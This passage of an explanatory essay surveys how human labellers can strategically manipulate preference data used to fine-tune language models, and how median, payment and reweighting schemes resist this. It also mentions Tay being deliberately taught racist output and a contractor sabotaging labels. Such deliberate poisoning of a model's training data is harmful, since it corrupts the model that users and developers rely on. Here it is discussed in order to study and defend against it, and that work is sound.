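A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten workers want accurate answers, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh wants a slogan, with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.99 units of accuracy. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.1 units of the slogan and 0.995 units of emoji, which nobody cares about. Under the workers' true preferences, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.1. If the eleventh worker pretends to care only about emoji, B's score rises to 0.995 and B wins. Total satisfaction falls by about 90%, while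 the eleventh worker gains 0.1 units. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that one strategic worker can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The construction works only if the honest workers' preferences are weak compared with the strongest preference the system will accept.

A fully strategyproof method can give results that are just as bad. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a voting rule that can't be manipulated must either follow one fixed person or have at most two possible winners. Suppose the rule follows one worker out of ten, who likes A slightly more than B, while the other nine love B and care nothing for A. If each worker's satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1, the rule picks A for a total of 1, when B would have given nearly 10. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this to rules that use chance, and conclude that with *k* workers, a strategyproof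 method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible total.

### Taking the median of people's preferences

This limit applies when workers may have any preferences and the model's options may be of any kind. Kleine Buening and colleagues escape it by assuming that a developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

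1. The developer estimates each worker's weights from that worker's labels. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains the labels.)
2. Since the labels are noisy, the developer also works out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced them.
3. For each feature, the developer takes the median weight across workers. The ranges from the second step give a set of possible medians.
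4. The developer judges each possible model by its worst score over that set, and trains the one whose worst score is highest.

Suppose three workers give humour weights of −1, −0.2 and +0.5. The average is −0.23, so a developer who used it would make the model less humorous. If the third worker exaggerated to +2, the average would rise to +0.27 and the model would become more humorous. The median is −0.2 in both cases. The worker also has nothing to gain by lying about one feature to influence another, because the features are independent.

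If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would be each worker's best choice whatever the others did. With noisy labels, the guarantee is only approximate. With high probability, and leaving out a logarithmic term, a worker can gain no more than a constant times

*κ* × √(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of pairs the worker labels, and *κ* is larger when those pairs are a poor guide to the different ways the model could end up behaving. Four times as many labels halve the limit.

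The model's quality is also worse. The proven upper limit on how far it falls short of the best possible model has two parts. One part, proportional to √(*d*/*k*), comes from using the median instead of the average. The other, proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*), comes from errors in estimating the weights. Going from 10 workers to 40 halves the first part, but each worker must label 16 times as many pairs to keep the second from growing. The actual loss may be much smaller than this limit.

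The first part of the limit also depends on the median approaching the average as the number of workers grows. This happens when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. If 70% of workers give humour a weight of −0.2 and 30% give it +1, the average is +0.16 and the median is −0.2, however many workers there are. The method would then suppress humour, even though more humour would increase total satisfaction because the minority likes it much more than the majority dislikes it.

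The proof also makes the strong assumption that features are independent. It no longer applies when one feature limits another. For example, a developer can't freely make answers both shorter and more thorough.

### Charging people for their influence

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use payments instead. They imagine several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and how much it values different answers. The developer trains the model to maximize the total reported value, minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Without further payments, a group can usually gain by understating the value of the answers it likes least.

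To prevent this, the developer charges each group for the loss it causes the others:

charge = (the others' total value if the group had not taken part) − (the others' total value from the model actually trained).

In the earlier example with answers A and B, ignoring the penalty, the result would be A without worker 1. If worker 1 reports honestly, the result is still A, so worker 1 pays nothing and keeps 0.50. If worker 1 lies to get B, worker 2's satisfaction falls from 0.50 to zero, so worker 1 pays 0.50 and keeps only 0.25. An honest worker 2 pays 0.25, because without worker 2 the result would have been B.

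Honesty is each group's best choice whatever the others report, and the developer never has to check whether a report is true. The charge rises with the harm done to others, so unlike a fixed bonus, it also deters people who care strongly about the outcome. But everyone has to be able to put a monetary value on their interest in the outcome and pay the charge. That may suit hospitals, but crowd workers expect to earn money, and a developer who deducted charges from their wages would have trouble recruiting them.

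Calculating the charges also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out. Sun and colleagues suggest using versions saved during the main training instead, which weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra training early, which can make some charges negative.

Researchers tested the charges on versions of the language model Llama 2 with two simulated groups, one that valued harmless answers and one that valued humour. A group got a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or its differences from the other group, but the charge outweighed the gain. A second pair of simulated groups had to agree on how to summarise Reddit posts.

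### Giving accurate workers more weight

Workers can also compete for influence. In the scheme of Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each worker states a probability that the first of two answers is the better one, and the developer takes a weighted average of these. The developer then releases the model, sees which answer customers prefer, and multiplies each worker's weight by

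1 − *α* × (squared error of the worker's forecast),

where *α* sets how harshly the developer punishes errors. This is the quadratic scoring rule again, with influence as the reward instead of money. Suppose a worker puts the probability at 0.7. The average squared error is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for exaggerating to 1. If *α* is 0.1 and the worker is right about the probabilities, then after 100 such comparisons an honest worker can expect about two and a half times as much weight as one who always exaggerates.

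Unlike the other two schemes, this one needs an outcome to check labels against. Hao and Duan use customers' preferences as the truth, so an honest worker whose taste differs from the customers' will lose influence. A developer who can observe what customers prefer may also need workers' opinions less.

The proof assumes that workers want as much weight as possible over the whole period. A worker with a political aim could earn weight by being accurate about recipes, then use it by lying about elections. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the related criticism that workers care about how the model behaves, not about the estimates made along the way.

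This difference in motives also explains why Hao and Duan find that the median encourages lying. In their version, each worker wants the developer to choose their report as the median, so the workers all move towards the same number. The fifth rater in the earlier example only wanted a result close to 7, and didn't care whose report produced it.

| Scheme | What people are assumed to want | Check on their reports | Evidence |
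|---|---|---|---|
| Median (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | A model they like | None | Proofs |
| Charges (Sun and colleagues) | A model they like, at a low charge | None | Proofs and simulated groups |
| Reweighting (Hao and Duan) | As much weight as possible | Customers' later preferences | Proofs and simulated workers |

### Answering as a random worker would

A simpler strategyproof rule is to draw a worker at random for each question and have the model answer as that worker would. Workers can't gain by lying, because their reports matter only when they are drawn, and then the model follows those reports exactly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a single model can have the same average effect by giving different answers in the right proportions.

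They also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons already works like this, if workers always choose the answer they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of questions. In the Borda example, two workers gained by lying because the model always gave the top-scoring answer, so a lie about A and C could decide between A and B. Here the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities it has learned, and each label has the same average effect as a vote on its own pair. Workers can still gain by lying if their choices are inconsistent. For example, someone who slightly prefers A and would honestly pick it 60% of the time gains by picking it every time.

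Like the median, a random draw ignores how much people care. In the worst case, it can lose nearly all the possible satisfaction, because a few people feel strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, which were about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and AI answers (this last set from 2,387 people). The researchers calculated what each rule would have done with these choices but did not test whether people would answer differently under different rules.

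### Do people try to steer a model?

None of these schemes has been tested on human workers who had a reason to manipulate it, but some evidence suggests that people change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants recruited through Prolific played a game in which a partner proposed how to split $10. If the participant refused, neither got anything. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training.

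Participants who thought they were training an AI refused more offers of $1 to $3 (*p* = 0.01), but treated fairer offers the same as the other group did. In a second experiment, people refused more of these low offers even when they were told that only others would meet the AI. Participants received 5% of the result of one round out of 24, so refusing $3 cost them 15 cents if the researchers drew that round, or less than a cent on average. But the bonuses in peer prediction are often just as small.

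The same researchers reported five such studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The participants made choices with money at stake rather than labelling, and most people would approve of their aim. The studies show that people will give up a little money to teach an AI something, but they don't show how many would falsify labels for a political cause.

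Treiman and colleagues also mention a less benign example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. These users were unpaid and had chosen to take part, so their behavior is weak evidence about ordinary crowd workers. The contractor who picked the worst answers to sabotage a model was paid, but that story comes from a single anonymous account.

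Even a strategyproof rule may not make people honest. In an experiment in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024), participants could never do better than to report their true favourite outcome. A statistical model of their choices predicts that about 37% would report truthfully when they could see their partners' final reports first, and about 51% when they could see tentative reports that might still change. These predictions broadly matched what participants did. Many of the false reports probably did not leave the participant worse off. For example, once the fifth rater knows that the others have given 3, 4, 4 and 5, every report from 0 to 10 leaves the median at 4, so the rater has no reason either to lie or to be honest.
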